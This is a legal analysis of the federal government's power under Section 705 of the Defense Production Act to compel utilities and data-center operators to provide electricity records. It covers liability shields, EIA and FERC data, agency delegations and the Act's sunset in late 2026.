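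I doubt that this opening would help many providers. The remark wasn't necessary to the decision, and Fletcher didn't specify what kind of guarantee would be enough. If a promise to a customer could defeat a federal demand, any company could withhold its records by making one. BIS already maintains that the duty to answer a survey overrides a nondisclosure agreement. Many confidentiality clauses also allow disclosures required by law, sometimes only if the provider warns the tenant first, so a provider could answer without breaching the contract. If the clause mentions only subpoenas and court orders, a cautious provider might wait for a BIS subpoena before answering a survey letter.

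How specific a demand is could matter more than the contract. In *Golden Valley*, the DEA named three addresses. Fletcher contrasted this with *Peters v. United States* (1988), in which the same court threw out a subpoena to the manager of a labor camp housing 150 families. Immigration officials wanted records on any undocumented residents, without naming them, and the immigration statute didn't authorize demands about unidentified people.

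A request for the readings of every customer above 50 megawatts would also cover customers officials hadn't identified. Section 705 supports such a request better than the immigration law in *Peters* did, because a study of an industry necessarily covers companies as a group, but the study has to be real. If officials wanted the readings to find an unknown developer hiding a training run, a utility could liken the demand to the one in *Peters*.

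Later decisions have made courts more careful about detailed electricity data. In *Naperville Smart Meter Awareness v. City of Naperville* (2018), a different appeals court held that a city utility conducted a search when it recorded homes' electricity use every 15 minutes, because the readings could reveal what people did indoors. It found the search reasonable. A data center's tenant would have a weaker claim, based on business secrecy, because the readings would not expose anyone's home life. But the decision suggests that a judge may treat a year of 15-minute readings differently from twelve monthly totals.

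Utilities must also follow state rules on customer data. California, for example, restricts utilities from sharing customers' consumption data, but its statute allows disclosures that federal law requires, so a utility there could answer a valid Section 705 demand without breaking the state rule. Where a state has no such exception, the Constitution's Supremacy Clause gives the federal demand priority over a conflicting state rule, but only if the demand falls within Section 705.

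State rules may have more influence on voluntary requests. Colorado regulators adopted a test under which a utility can release combined data only if the group has at least 15 customers and none accounts for 15 percent or more of the total. The test works well for a neighborhood of houses but badly for data centers, because one customer can easily use half of the group's electricity. If an official asked a utility to volunteer its total data-center load in one county, the utility might reply that state rules prevented it from answering. The official would then have a practical reason to use compulsion.

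### What Section 707 protects

A respondent that answers may still worry that a tenant will sue it or a state regulator will fine it. Under Section 707 of the DPA, nobody is liable for "damages or penalties" for anything resulting "directly or indirectly" from complying with a rule, regulation or order under the Act. As written, the section bars both a tenant's claim for breach of a confidentiality clause, which is a claim for damages, and a state commission's fine, which is a penalty.

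The shield is valuable to a utility because the scope of Section 705 is unsettled, and the protection lasts even if a court later finds the rule or order invalid. It also makes courts less likely to settle the scope, because a utility can avoid both prosecution and liability by complying, and would be taking a legal risk largely for its customers' benefit by refusing.

It is less clear which kinds of demand the shield in Section 707 covers. That section refers to a "rule, regulation, or order", while Section 706, on the powers of the courts, also lists subpoenas. A tenant could argue that Congress deliberately left subpoenas out of the shield. A survey letter isn't clearly an order either.

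I think a judge would probably protect a provider that answered a mandatory survey. BIS sends its surveys under regulations that require recipients to answer, so a provider that answers is complying with a regulation. If BIS goes to court to enforce a subpoena, the judge issues an order under Section 705 itself. Courts have also been flexible about formalities under other parts of the Act. In *Eastern Air Lines v. McDonnell Douglas* (1976), an appeals court excused an aircraft maker for late deliveries caused by the military's informal requests for priority as well as its formal ones. A provider could reduce the remaining risk by asking BIS to cite the regulation in its letter.

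A purely voluntary answer is much riskier. If BIS asks for monthly totals and the provider also sends fifteen-minute readings with tenants' names, the extra disclosure doesn't result from compliance with any requirement. Section 708 wouldn't protect a reply to an informal request either. It gives companies a defense to contract claims only when they act under an approved voluntary agreement and action taken during an emergency was the main cause of the breach.

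Section 707 also doesn't protect a respondent from every consequence of answering a demand. It doesn't stop a tenant from moving its servers to another building when the contract ends. It doesn't expressly bar an injunction either, so a tenant that learned of a demand in advance might ask a court to stop the provider from complying. And the government won't reimburse a respondent that pays a claim anyway. In *Hercules v. United States* (1996), the Supreme Court said that Section 707 provides immunity, not indemnity. The companies in that case had made the herbicide Agent Orange for the military, settled with veterans who said it had harmed them, and then tried to recover the money from the government.

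A small change in the Act's wording may help companies that work for a respondent. The 1950 text protected a person from liability resulting from "his compliance", and the current text omits "his". A contractor that reads the meters in a colocation building could therefore claim protection for giving the provider data it needs to comply, even if BIS had never sent the contractor a demand.

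## Whether the government already has adequate data

Before demanding data from a provider or utility under the Defense Production Act, officials must define the scope and purpose of the inquiry and make sure that no other agency already has adequate data. For electricity use at data centers, the second condition was fairly easy to meet in 2026. It will get harder if the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the Energy Department's statistics agency, goes ahead in 2027 with a survey of every American data center of at least one megawatt.

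### The two conditions and who applies them

The U.S. Congress didn't specify in Section 705(a) who counts as the "competent authority" that must define an inquiry's scope and purpose, or when data from a "Federal or other responsible agency" are "adequate and authoritative".

BIS's regulation on the two conditions, 15 CFR 702.2, differs from the statute in ways that could decide a case. The regulation counts existing data only if they are "already available to BIS", a qualification that isn't in the statute and favors the government. But it also replaces "responsible agency" with "authoritative source", which favors respondents because the new term could include a private body such as a grid operator. CustomsMobile's *Scope and purpose of surveys*, an unofficial copy of the regulation, had the same wording in February 2026.

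When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the regulation in 2015, it said a survey could ask for the same information another agency has if BIS had no way to get it from that agency. BIS staff "of appropriate competence and authority" check each survey against the conditions. The regulation doesn't name an official and doesn't require anyone to publish the finding or show it to respondents. The White House budget office's paperwork review is a partial outside check, but a company would normally see only the description of the survey's aims in BIS's letter.

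A judge would probably review both findings, though not very closely. The nearest model is *United States v. Powell* (1964), in which the Supreme Court held that the Internal Revenue Service must show that a summons has a legitimate purpose, that the information may be relevant to that purpose, that the agency followed the required procedure, and that it doesn't already have the information. Congress wrote a condition similar to the last one into Section 705 itself, so a utility's argument should be at least as strong as a taxpayer's. Courts also generally hold agencies to their own regulations.

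The government could reply that Section 705 leaves the need for information to the President's discretion. But the word "discretion" appears in the sentence on what information is necessary or appropriate, not in the later sentence that contains the two conditions. The government could also cite Section 709, which exempts DPA regulations from sections 551 to 559 of title 5, the part of the Administrative Procedure Act on how agencies make rules and hold hearings. That exemption doesn't cover the same Act's provisions on judicial review, which start at section 701. A respondent could therefore still ask a judge whether BIS had looked for existing data and had a sensible reason for finding them inadequate, though few judges would want to compare the datasets themselves.

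### What federal bodies held in late 2026

EIA's regular electricity surveys are the main federal source, and none has a separate category for data centers. In a notice proposing to continue the surveys for three years, EIA (2025) reported that about 1,700 companies file the full Form 861 on their retail electricity sales each year, and a similar number of small companies file a short version. A sample of 650 also reports monthly sales to residential, commercial, industrial and transportation customers. Sales to data centers are usually included in the commercial total.

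EIA collects hourly figures on Form 930 from 63 balancing authorities, the organizations that keep supply and demand equal across a region. One of them, PJM, runs the grid in all or part of 13 states and Washington, D.C. Demand there can exceed 150,000 megawatts on a hot day, so a 100-megawatt data center would add less than a tenth of one percent to the total. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate transmission and wholesale power, also collects hourly demand for whole areas on its Form 714.

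For power plants, however, EIA collects fuel use and output plant by plant on Forms 860 and 923. Some plants also report the "source and disposition of electricity" in a supplement, meaning where their power came from and where it went. If a data center has its own gas turbines, EIA may already have much of what BIS would want from the turbine company.

EIA began collecting data directly from data centers in 2026. On 25 March, EIA (2026) announced three voluntary pilot studies in Texas, Washington state and the area around Northern Virginia and Washington, D.C. It had identified 196 companies there and planned to ask each about at least one site. In a letter to Senator Elizabeth Warren two weeks later, EIA (2026) said the topics included annual electricity use, on-site generation, cooling and servers. It planned a second round of pilots in at least three more states by the end of September,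 followed by a mandatory national survey.

EIA proposed the national survey, Form EIA-872, on 27 November. According to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026), the form would go to 1,400 respondents once a year, starting in 2027 with data for the previous year. EIA would publish the results only in aggregate. Its notice doesn't list the questions or specify whether companies would have to answer, though the April letter suggests they would. Comments are due by 26 January 2027, and the form still needs clearance from the budget office.

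The government may soon collect more data. On 1 December, Congress passed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, a bill mainly meant to speed up power and infrastructure projects (Blum, 2026, *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth*). The House vote was 249–176, and the bill then went to President Trump for his signature (Boudreaux, 2026, *Federal bill boosting energy grid, data center buildout heads to Trump's desk*). The bill would make EIA revise Form 861 to cover sites with computing loads, according to 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), a Taiwanese news report that draws on the legal site JD Supra.

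The same report describes a FERC-approved plan, apparently for PJM's region, that requires utilities to enter customers of 50 megawatts or more in a registry of large loads. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability rules for the grid, has also submitted proposed standards to FERC. *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (Walton, 2026) reports that these would apply to computing loads of at least 50 megawatts connected at 100 kilovolts or more. *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026) reports that NERC and PJM sent FERC separate proposals in November. The standards concern grid stability, and nothing suggests that they would create a federal file of meter readings.

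| Collection | Respondent | Level of detail | Frequency | Identifies a single data center? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EIA Forms 861 and 861M | Utilities and other sellers | Retail sales, with monthly figures by broad customer group | Yearly, and monthly for a sample | No |
| EIA Form 930 | 63 balancing authorities | Total demand in each area | Hourly | No |
| FERC Form 714 | Balancing authorities and large utilities | Total demand in each area | Hourly figures, filed yearly | No |
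| EIA Forms 860 and 923 | Power plants | Generators, fuel and output | Yearly, and monthly for some plants | Only through a power plant on its site |
| EIA pilots, 2026 | Data-center companies in selected areas, voluntarily | Annual use and site characteristics | Once | Yes, in the responses |
| EIA-872, proposed | Data centers of 1 MW or more | Energy use and site characteristics | Yearly from 2027 | Yes to EIA, but not in published results |
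| Revised Form 861, in the December bill | Utilities | Sites with computing loads | Probably yearly | Possibly |
| Large-load registry | Utilities, apparently in PJM's region | Customers of 50 MW or more | Unclear | Probably |
| NERC standards, proposed | Computing sites of 50 MW or more | Reliability information | Unclear | Probably, though not by metered use |

### How the data compare with what BIS would need

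Whether these data are adequate depends on what BIS is trying to find out, so the definition of scope and purpose also largely determines whether the second condition is met. If BIS had wanted only the total electricity use of data centers in each region, it could have shown in December 2026 that no federal agency had a reliable figure. According to Voltgrid News, EIA stated in its notice that no source comprehensively measures energy use at data centers.

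The pilots don't change this. EIA wrote that the pilot data would not be official government statistics, and Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2026) pointed out that the pilots covered only a fraction of the country's data centers and let a company report on just one of its sites. Companies that expected awkward results could decline to take part. The head of EIA told Reuters that the agency would build up a "patchwork quilt" of knowledge before launching a regular survey (Kearney). EIA had reason to go slowly, since a lawsuit had halted its 2024 survey of cryptocurrency miners.

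A respondent could point instead to expert estimates. The *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), from the federally funded Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, estimates that data centers could use 649 terawatt-hours in 2030, or 11.8 percent of American electricity. The report bases this on equipment shipments and models of how much power each device uses. It is probably authoritative enough to count, but BIS can't use a national model to determine how much unused power a particular data center has.

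Grist's *Data centers went from about 3% of Oregon's electricity use* (2026) describes a Harvard-led study estimating that 403 data centers together use roughly 82 terawatt-hours a year, an average of about 23 megawatts each. The figure is useful for checking a national total, but no agency produced it, so it would count only under the looser wording of BIS's regulation. An estimate also can't easily substitute for metered data in a survey meant to replace estimates.

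Respondents will have a much better case once Form EIA-872 is in use. Its one-megawatt threshold would cover any data center large enough to hold a reportable AI cluster. If EIA repeats its pilot questions, it will also collect the ratio of a site's total power to the power its computers use, which would let officials separate the power used for computing from the power used for cooling. A second survey from BIS would then look like the duplication Congress meant to prevent, if its purpose were to study regional demand.

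EIA's yearly figures would still not show how a site's load changed during the year. A site that grew steadily from zero to 100 megawatts over a year would use about 438,000 megawatt-hours, the same as a site that ran at 50 megawatts all year. BIS couldn't tell from the annual totals that the first site ended the year with twice the load of the second, a difference that matters a great deal to a study of available capacity. Monthly totals would show it, but no federal body is known to collect them for individual data centers.

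The gap is even wider for fifteen-minute readings of each tenant's electricity use, because no agency has comparable data. BIS could therefore show most easily that existing data are inadequate when its requests are most intrusive. But those requests have the weakest connection to a study of industrial supply, so BIS would gain little by asking for more detail than its study needs.

Congress wrote that data "are available", in the present tense, and a form that EIA has only proposed has not produced any data. BIS could reasonably send a survey in early 2027 without waiting for EIA. But by late 2027, with EIA's first responses coming in, a company could fairly ask why BIS hadn't waited a few months for the totals.

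### Data that EIA holds but cannot share

EIA plans to collect companies' answers under the Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act of 2018. Under that law, an agency that promises confidentiality can use the data only for statistics, and it can't disclose a respondent's identifiable data for any other purpose without consent. An employee who knowingly breaks the promise commits a felony. EIA could publish a total for Virginia, but it couldn't give BIS one company's answers for an investigation of that company.

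BIS would say that data it can't lawfully obtain aren't available. Its 2015 explanation of the regulation supports that reading, as does its practice of asking companies for facts they have already given the Census Bureau in confidence.

A respondent could object that BIS added the words "to BIS" itself. Congress asked whether data are available from any federal agency, evidently to spare companies from answering the same question twice. On BIS's reading, the more strictly another agency promises to keep data secret, the more freely BIS can collect the same facts under rules that allow more uses. A company that answered EIA frankly because of that promise might feel cheated.

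BIS has the better argument about records of individual sites, since "available" ordinarily means obtainable. Its argument is weaker if aggregate figures would be enough, because EIA could prepare a special table for BIS, for example on data-center demand by grid region, without revealing any company's answers. A judge might reasonably expect BIS to request such a table before surveying anyone. A data-center operator could also consent to EIA sharing its answers with BIS, which would make those data available too. A utility couldn't consent on its customers' behalf, because the answers would belong to the operators that gave them.

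The revised Form 861 could matter more than the new survey because EIA already publishes much of what utilities report on the form, company by company. If EIA published data on computing sites the same way, BIS could not cite a data-sharing problem. But EIA may well keep site-level data confidential, and the bill apparently concerns yearly statistics rather than detailed readings.

### State regulators and public utilities

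The phrase "Federal or other responsible agency" must include some agencies that aren't federal, or the word "other" would add nothing. Congress didn't define "responsible", which could mean either trustworthy or in charge of the subject. A state utility commission fits both senses. Commissions set rates, can order utilities to produce records, and see load forecasts for data centers when utilities ask to build new power plants.

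Data held by state commissions helps a respondent most when a survey concentrates on one state. If BIS wanted only the total data-center load in Oregon, it should ask the state's commission first. Grist reports that data centers' share of the state's electricity use rose from about 3 percent to about 23 percent in a decade, so someone has already calculated a usable total. For a national study, BIS would have to combine records from dozens of commissions that may define data centers differently, and it could plausibly call the result inadequate. Utilities also file some of their forecasts under seal. If a commission couldn't legally release them, the same question would arise as with EIA's confidential answers.

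PJM and NERC are private organizations, so their registries probably don't count as data from an "agency" under the statute, but they could count as an "authoritative source" under BIS's regulation. A utility that had already entered a customer in PJM's registry could insist that BIS get the customer's name and size there, if PJM was free to share them. The utility would still have to supply the customer's monthly electricity use if the registry didn't record it.

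A colocation provider that buys power from a publicly owned utility, such as the Tennessee Valley Authority or a city's power department, could argue that adequate data on its building's total load are available from a responsible agency, and that BIS should ask the utility. The argument wouldn't cover individual tenants' use. A city utility could also argue that BIS must request its data before compelling it to provide them. That would delay BIS briefly at most, since it could send a survey as soon as the utility refused.

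### Drafting a scope and purpose

A statement along these lines should pass:

> The Defense Department has asked BIS to assess whether electricity supply will limit the AI computing that American companies can provide for defense programs through 2029. BIS will survey operators of data centers with more than 20 megawatts of contracted power in four grid regions, and the utilities that serve them. For each site, respondents will report contracted capacity, monthly energy use and monthly peak demand in 2026. Utilities will also report requests for power they could not meet. EIA, FERC, the grid operators and the relevant state commissions have told BIS they cannot supply monthly figures by site. BIS will collect the data once and use them only for this assessment.

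The statement identifies a capability, a defense customer and a reason for each item. Comparing peak demand with contracted capacity shows how much of that capacity is unused, and the unmet requests show where supply is already short. BIS has also asked the agencies most likely to have the data, so a judge would have something concrete to review.

This one should fail:

> To improve oversight of advanced AI, BIS will collect fifteen-minute electricity readings for every customer above 20 megawatts so that it can identify undisclosed training runs.

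No agency has the electricity readings BIS is requesting. It is clear what BIS wants and why, but the request fails because finding undisclosed training runs isn't part of any known DPA program. Adding "in support of the national defense" wouldn't help unless BIS also changed the questions.

BIS couldn't safely send the first statement while pursuing the aim of the second. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court rejected the Commerce Department's reason for adding a citizenship question to the census. The department had said that the Justice Department needed the data to enforce voting rights, but the evidence showed that Commerce officials had wanted the question before they looked for an agency to request it. If officials planned a search for hidden AI clusters and only afterward persuaded a defense office to ask for a supply study, a court could rely on their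 emails to reject even a carefully written statement.

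## Which department could ask, and how long the power lasts

When Trump revoked the 2023 AI order, he ended the instruction to collect reports on AI clusters, but he left in place BIS's authority to conduct surveys, which doesn't depend on an order about AI. Congress gave the power in Section 705 to the President. In *Executive Order 13603* (2012), President Obama delegated it to department heads and let them delegate it to other officials, as Commerce did with BIS. BIS's 2015 survey regulations are also still in force.

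BIS could therefore survey data-center operators without a new AI order. Obama told Commerce to carry out "industry analyses to assess capabilities of the industrial base" to support the national defense, which is close to the wording Congress used for industry studies in Section 705. He didn't list the industries or require the President to approve each study. He also required Commerce to cooperate with the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security and other agencies, which fits BIS's practice of running surveys at another agency's request.

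The law firm Covington's *Adjusting Certain Delegations* (2026) calls the 2012 order the government's operating manual for the DPA. Trump amended the order twice in 2026 instead of replacing it, so he evidently regards it as valid. In the first of these amendments, he also clarified that his 2025 order declaring an energy emergency requires agency heads to recommend an action to him only if he alone has the power to take it, not if he or an earlier president has already delegated that power to them.

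The main obstacle to a new AI survey is political. The 2012 order does not require BIS to study AI, and a president who prefers voluntary agreements can tell BIS not to.

### Whether electricity belongs to the Energy Department

Obama divided the power to issue priority orders and allocate resources by type of resource. He gave Agriculture the power over food, Health and Human Services over health resources, Transportation over civil transportation, Defense over water, and Energy over "all forms of energy". Commerce got all other materials, services and facilities. He defined energy to include electricity, along with its production, conservation, use, control and distribution, so a data center's electricity use falls under the Energy Department.

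This division applies to priority orders and allocations, though a utility could cite it to argue that BIS has no authority to ask about electricity. Obama delegated the information power in a separate section, to the head of each agency "in carrying out the delegated authorities" under the Act and the order. Under that wording, whether an official can ask a question depends on the task the official is carrying out, and not only on the subject of the question. If Commerce is studying how much computing American companies can supply, it can ask about electricity, just as it might ask a drug manufacturer about shipping even though Transportation is responsible for trucks.

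Commerce's duty to analyze industries also has no exception for energy. BIS seems to have read the duty that way when it drafted its questionnaire for nuclear plants, which asked how much electricity they produced.

The utility has a better argument if BIS follows an unanswered survey with a subpoena. Obama's 2012 order applies the Section 705 subpoena power to four groups of tasks: priority orders and allocations (part II of the order), Title III support for production (part III), an annual report on the side deals that foreign governments demand when they buy American weapons, and the Treasury secretary's functions in reviewing foreign investment. The duty to analyze industries is in part I, which isn't on that list. BIS's regulations allow it to subpoena a company that doesn't answer a survey, but the order doesn't clearly support doing so for a pure industry study.

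BIS has two replies. Obama introduced the list with "shall include", so it may not be complete. Commerce also has powers under parts II and III and could connect its study to one of them, for example by linking a survey of colocation providers to its power to allocate facilities. A survey of utilities would be harder to link, because Commerce's general allocation power excludes energy.

The government might also point out that Obama's order disclaims creating any right that a private party can enforce in court. A utility would answer that it is challenging the official's power to subpoena it, not claiming a right under the order. The President never gave this official that power, it would argue, and an official can't use a power that belongs to someone else. That argument seems sound, but winning might only delay the subpoena until an authorized official signed one.

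An Energy Department subpoena to a utility would avoid the problem. The department has the allocation power over electricity and is already using Title III for the energy projects in Trump's April 2026 determinations. Those determinations also relate to his declaration of an energy emergency, according to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *President Trump Invokes War Powers, Issues Determinations on Energy Grid* (2026). Before using its allocation power, the department must determine in writing that the program it supports is necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense, but the energy secretary can make that determination.

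However, the Energy Department lacks BIS's experience and has no known regulations for industry surveys. Its DPA regulations, in 10 CFR part 217, mainly cover priority orders and allocations, and their inspection rules are for checking compliance with those regulations. A utility could object that the department lacks the regulations Section 705 requires for a general survey of electricity use, and the department might have to write them. It would also have to explain why it couldn't use data from EIA, which is part of the same department. It would probably say that the confidentiality law prevents EIA from sharing companies' answers, even within the department.

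Other agencies could demand records too, because Obama gave Title III powers to 14 departments and agencies, including NASA and the CIA, and Section 705 powers come with them. This conflicts with BIS's claim, in its 2025 filing with the budget office, that its usual customers lack the legal authority to make companies answer. BIS may have meant that those customers have no general duty to study industries and no survey regulations, which fairly describes NASA. NASA could demand records to support its own Title III purchase, but it would have trouble connecting that purchase to a utility's customers.

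### The March and September 2026 amendments

Both 2026 amendments concern Section 101(c) of the DPA, which lets the President require that certain contracts get priority, or allocate materials, equipment and services, to maximize domestic energy supplies. Under the original 2012 order, Commerce held this power, but only the energy secretary could find that an item was critical and essential.

On 13 March 2026, Trump gave the power to the energy secretary as well as the commerce secretary and let each use it independently. The text, published in the Federal Register as *Adjusting Certain Delegations Under the Defense Production Act* (2026), did not change the rule on findings.

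The second order, the White House's *Adjusting Certain Delegations Under the Defense Production Act* (2026), which Trump signed on 8 September, made four changes:

- The interior secretary now shares the power over priority orders and allocations for energy. Interior and Energy each have it for the forms of energy "under their purview" and can use it independently.
- Either of them can determine that an energy program is necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense.
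- Interior, Commerce and Energy each have the Section 101(c) power, and the energy secretary's exclusive role in making findings is gone.
- If two secretaries disagree about competing demands for energy, the dispute goes first to the National Energy Dominance Council, a White House body. The National Security Council joins in if the matter involves military operations or national defense infrastructure.

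Trump left the section on information and subpoenas unchanged, but he made it more useful to Commerce by rewriting the Section 101(c) delegation. The new delegation is in part II of the 2012 order, which the subpoena power covers. Commerce can now decide by itself whether transformers, for example, are scarce, critical and essential to building energy facilities, and it can subpoena the information it needs to decide. This weakens the argument that electricity is outside Commerce's responsibilities.

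Section 101(c) also has its own purpose, maximizing energy supplies, so an official who used it wouldn't have to connect a utility to the military. But the records would have to help with a decision about energy supply. A utility's total data-center load and its list of unmet requests for power might qualify, since they show how urgently it needs new equipment. Readings from one tenant's servers would be much harder to justify.

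The September order matters less for Interior's role in surveys than it seems to, because Interior already had Title III powers and could already demand information to support them. Trump didn't define "purview", but Interior manages oil, gas and coal leasing on federal land and runs hydroelectric dams, so the word should cover energy from those sources. Applying it to a commercial utility's customer meters in Virginia would be a stretch. Interior might have a stronger case under Section 101(c), since Trump didn't repeat "purview" there.

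The table shows which tasks could support a demand after these changes.

| Department | Task the demand would support | Records that fit the task | Subpoena power in the 2012 order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce | Analyzing an industry's capability | Capacity and monthly use at data centers, and the power their utilities can supply | Not listed |
| Commerce | Allocating facilities and services other than energy | Space and power at colocation sites | Listed |
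| Energy, or Interior within its purview | Issuing priority orders for energy or allocating it | Loads and deliveries at utilities | Listed |
| Commerce, Energy or Interior | Maximizing energy supplies under Section 101(c) | Regional demand, unmet requests for power and equipment shortages | Listed |
| Energy | Supporting energy projects under Title III | Regional demand and forecasts | Listed |

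None of these tasks is a search for undeclared training runs, so having a different department ask doesn't make such a search easier to justify.

Two departments could want the same records. The new dispute procedure doesn't cover that, since it deals with competing demands for resources. But if the Energy Department had already collected monthly loads and was free to share them, BIS would have to get them from that department.

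A president can also override the 2012 order's division of powers. In *Executive Order No. 14387*, Trump assigned the Section 101 powers over elemental phosphorus and glyphosate-based herbicides "notwithstanding" that order. He could do the same for electricity used in computing, and name BIS's survey as the task. That would settle which department could ask for the data, but an executive order can't add a purpose that Congress left out of the Act.

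### When the power ends

Section 717(a) sets an end date for nearly all of the DPA's powers, including those in Section 705. The only exceptions are Section 104, which limits wage controls and chemical weapons work, and three sections of Title VII: the liability shield in Section 707, the rules on voluntary agreements in Section 708, and the review of foreign takeovers in Section 721.

The DPA powers were due to expire on 30 September 2025, and Congress did not extend them in time. They lapsed for 42 days, from 1 October to 11 November, during a government shutdown. On 12 November, Trump signed a funding law that reopened the government. The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of Continuing Appropriations for FY2026 (Division A of P.L. 119-37)* (2025) lists an extension of the DPA among the law's provisions. A law passed that December then moved the end date to 30 September 2026.

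In August 2026, the Senate Appropriations Committee drafted another extension, *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), which moved the expiry date in Section 717(a) from 30 September to 11 December 2026. The Senate put its package of stopgap funding and extensions into a House bill on trade with Africa, and the House took it up on 1 September (Congressional Record, 2026). The Government Publishing Office's compilation of the DPA lists an amending law dated the next day, which is almost certainly this one. Two months later, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the stopgap was keeping a cybersecurity law from the same package in force until 11 December.

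No further extension is known as of 5 December 2026, so Section 705 has six days left. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarized reporting by Breaking Defense on 25 November, lawmakers had until 11 December to pass full-year funding or another stopgap. The White House was already asking for special treatment for some weapons programs in the next stopgap, which suggests it expected one. Congress could easily include a DPA extension again, as it did in September.

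If Congress does nothing, the government's temporary funding and the DPA will expire on the same day. BIS would then lose much of its staff's working time as well as its legal power, and few companies would receive a new survey during the lapse. The lapse would matter more if Congress funded the government but did not extend the DPA, because BIS would then have the staff to run surveys but not the legal power.

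### The two years after the Act ends

Section 705 entitles the President to obtain information "while this Act is in effect and for a period of two years thereafter". If the DPA ended on 11 December 2026, this power would apparently last until December 2028.

Section 717(a) ends Title VII, which includes Section 705. A company that received a demand in January 2027 could argue that Section 705, including its two-year clause, had ended with the rest of the title. Congress listed the sections it wanted to keep and left out Section 705. A judge would take this argument seriously, particularly because refusing a demand under Section 705 is a crime, and courts tend to resolve doubts about criminal laws in the defendant's favor.

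The government could answer that the company's reading makes the two-year clause meaningless. Courts try to give every phrase in a statute some effect, and they usually let a specific provision override a general one. The clause is specific to the information power, while Section 717(a) covers nearly everything in three titles. The company's reading would also end the confidentiality rule in Section 705(d) on the sunset date, which Congress is unlikely to have wanted because BIS would still hold years of survey answers.

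The phrase "while this Act is in effect" makes more sense if it refers to the powers that expire. The exempted sections never expire, so the Act is literally always in effect, and the two years would never begin. The information power would then be permanent, which is very hard to reconcile with Section 717(a).

The two sections seem to fit together best if Congress kept the information power for two years to finish business from before the sunset. Other provisions of the Act have the same aim. Section 706(b) lets the government sue or prosecute after a power ends over any "right, liability, or offense" that arose before it ended. Section 717(c) lets agencies carry out contracts and loan guarantees they made earlier. Officials doing that work would sometimes need records. For example, the Energy Department might have to check whether a company had spent its Title III money properly.

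On that reading, BIS would have a weak case for starting a study of data-center electricity in January 2027. It could argue that industry studies are part of the authority "under this section" and last as long as the section does. A utility could reply that a study is meant to help officials administer the Act, and that without the main powers in Titles I and III, officials would have little left to administer.

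The energy power in Section 101(c) may be an exception. When Congress added it in 1975, it specified that the DPA's expiration wouldn't affect that power unless a later law expressly provided otherwise. Section 717(a) ends Title I without mentioning Section 101(c), so it may not be express enough to end the energy power. If the power survives, Commerce, Energy and Interior would still administer part of the Act and would have a better reason to demand information about energy supplies during the two years.

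The 1975 provision protects Section 101(c) as it stood then, and Congress has since amended the conditions for using that section. The provision also doesn't mention Section 705, so officials would still need the two-year clause to compel an answer. The argument is still reasonable for a request about regional electricity supply, but no agency appears to have tried it.

No court appears to have decided what the two-year clause means. The 2025 lapse provided little evidence of how BIS understands it, because the government was shut down for the same 42 days.

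The issue could first arise with BIS's 3D-printing survey. Newsroom America carried the announcement on 16 November 2026, 25 days before the sunset. If a company refused to answer by a 10 December deadline, the government could still prosecute it after the sunset under Section 706(b), because the offense came before that date. If the deadline was 15 January and Congress hadn't extended the Act, the company could argue that it had committed no offense while Section 705 was in force. The government would have to argue that the duty to answer was a "liability" the company incurred when it received the survey, or rely on the two-year clause.

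An official who wanted electricity records would therefore be wise to send the demand, and have its deadline fall, well before the authority to issue it is due to expire. A respondent faces less risk in answering during a lapse, because the liability shield in Section 707 doesn't expire. A tenant might object that BIS had no authority to issue an order during the lapse, but the shield would give little protection if it failed whenever the government had exceeded its authority.

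### What the DPA Modernization Act would change

The *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (H.R. 7688; U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would do more than any other proposal to end this uncertainty. Representative Warren Davidson introduced it on 25 February 2026 with two Republican and two Democratic cosponsors, and the House Financial Services Committee approved it unanimously in April. According to the Congressional Research Service, it would move the sunset to 30 September 2031. Without an end date a few months away, BIS would have time for a long study or for a regulation requiring repeated reports.

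The bill would raise the maximum fine in Section 103 from $10,000 to $100,000. That section applies to violations of Title I, such as refusing a priority order. Section 705 has its own penalty clause, so the change to Section 103 wouldn't raise the fine for a utility that refused to hand over records.

Some of the bill's changes to Title I could still affect what officials can ask. The President can currently issue a priority order when he considers it "necessary or appropriate" to promote the national defense, and the bill would delete "or appropriate". If Congress left "or appropriate" in Section 705, officials could still collect information that was appropriate but not necessary, though they would have fewer priority orders to justify collecting it.

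The bill would also add an emergency condition, though a narrower one than the Congressional Research Service's summary suggests. The reported text puts the condition in the subsection on controlling how a material is distributed in the civilian market. The President could use that control only to address a declared emergency or disaster, and normally for no more than a year. Neither ordinary priority orders for defense contracts nor a study meant to support them would need an emergency. But a demand for data-center records would be harder to defend in peacetime if its only purpose was to prepare for rationing computing power among civilian customers.

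The bill would put more emphasis on public health events in its definition of national defense, which does little to support an electricity survey. It would also require agencies with DPA powers to report on their strategies for using them. Commerce might have to mention a planned survey of data centers in its report, and other agencies could then point out that they already had the data.

If Congress passes a long extension of the DPA, it could also bar officials from using the act to collect sensitive personal information. Such a ban would matter if a utility sent BIS its whole customer file, with names, home addresses and payment records. It would have little effect on a request limited to data centers, because a building's load in megawatts isn't personal information. BIS would mainly have to take care with the names of employees and of tenants who are individuals.

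There are few signs that H.R. 7688 will pass on its own. The Congressional Research Service found no companion bill in the Senate as of 13 August, and any bill that the current Congress hasn't passed dies when it ends on 3 January 2027. The annual defense authorization bill is a more likely route. Congress used it to extend the DPA in 2018. DiMolfetta reported that banks, utilities and other industries wanted to use this year's bill to renew, through 2035, the cybersecurity law that protects companies when they voluntarily share information about cyber threats.

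Lawmakers could put all of H.R. 7688 in the defense bill, or only a new sunset date, but they aren't known to have agreed to either. Changing only the date would keep Section 705 in force without settling what the two-year clause means, so the same dispute could return at the next deadline.

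## Recurring meter data, court enforcement and limits on use

The DPA's expiration matters little to a company that has already answered a one-time survey, but it matters to one that must keep reporting, because the government can require each new report only while its power to do so is in force. Repeated demands also look less like an industry study, and the authority to conduct such studies is the government's best legal basis for requesting electricity records.

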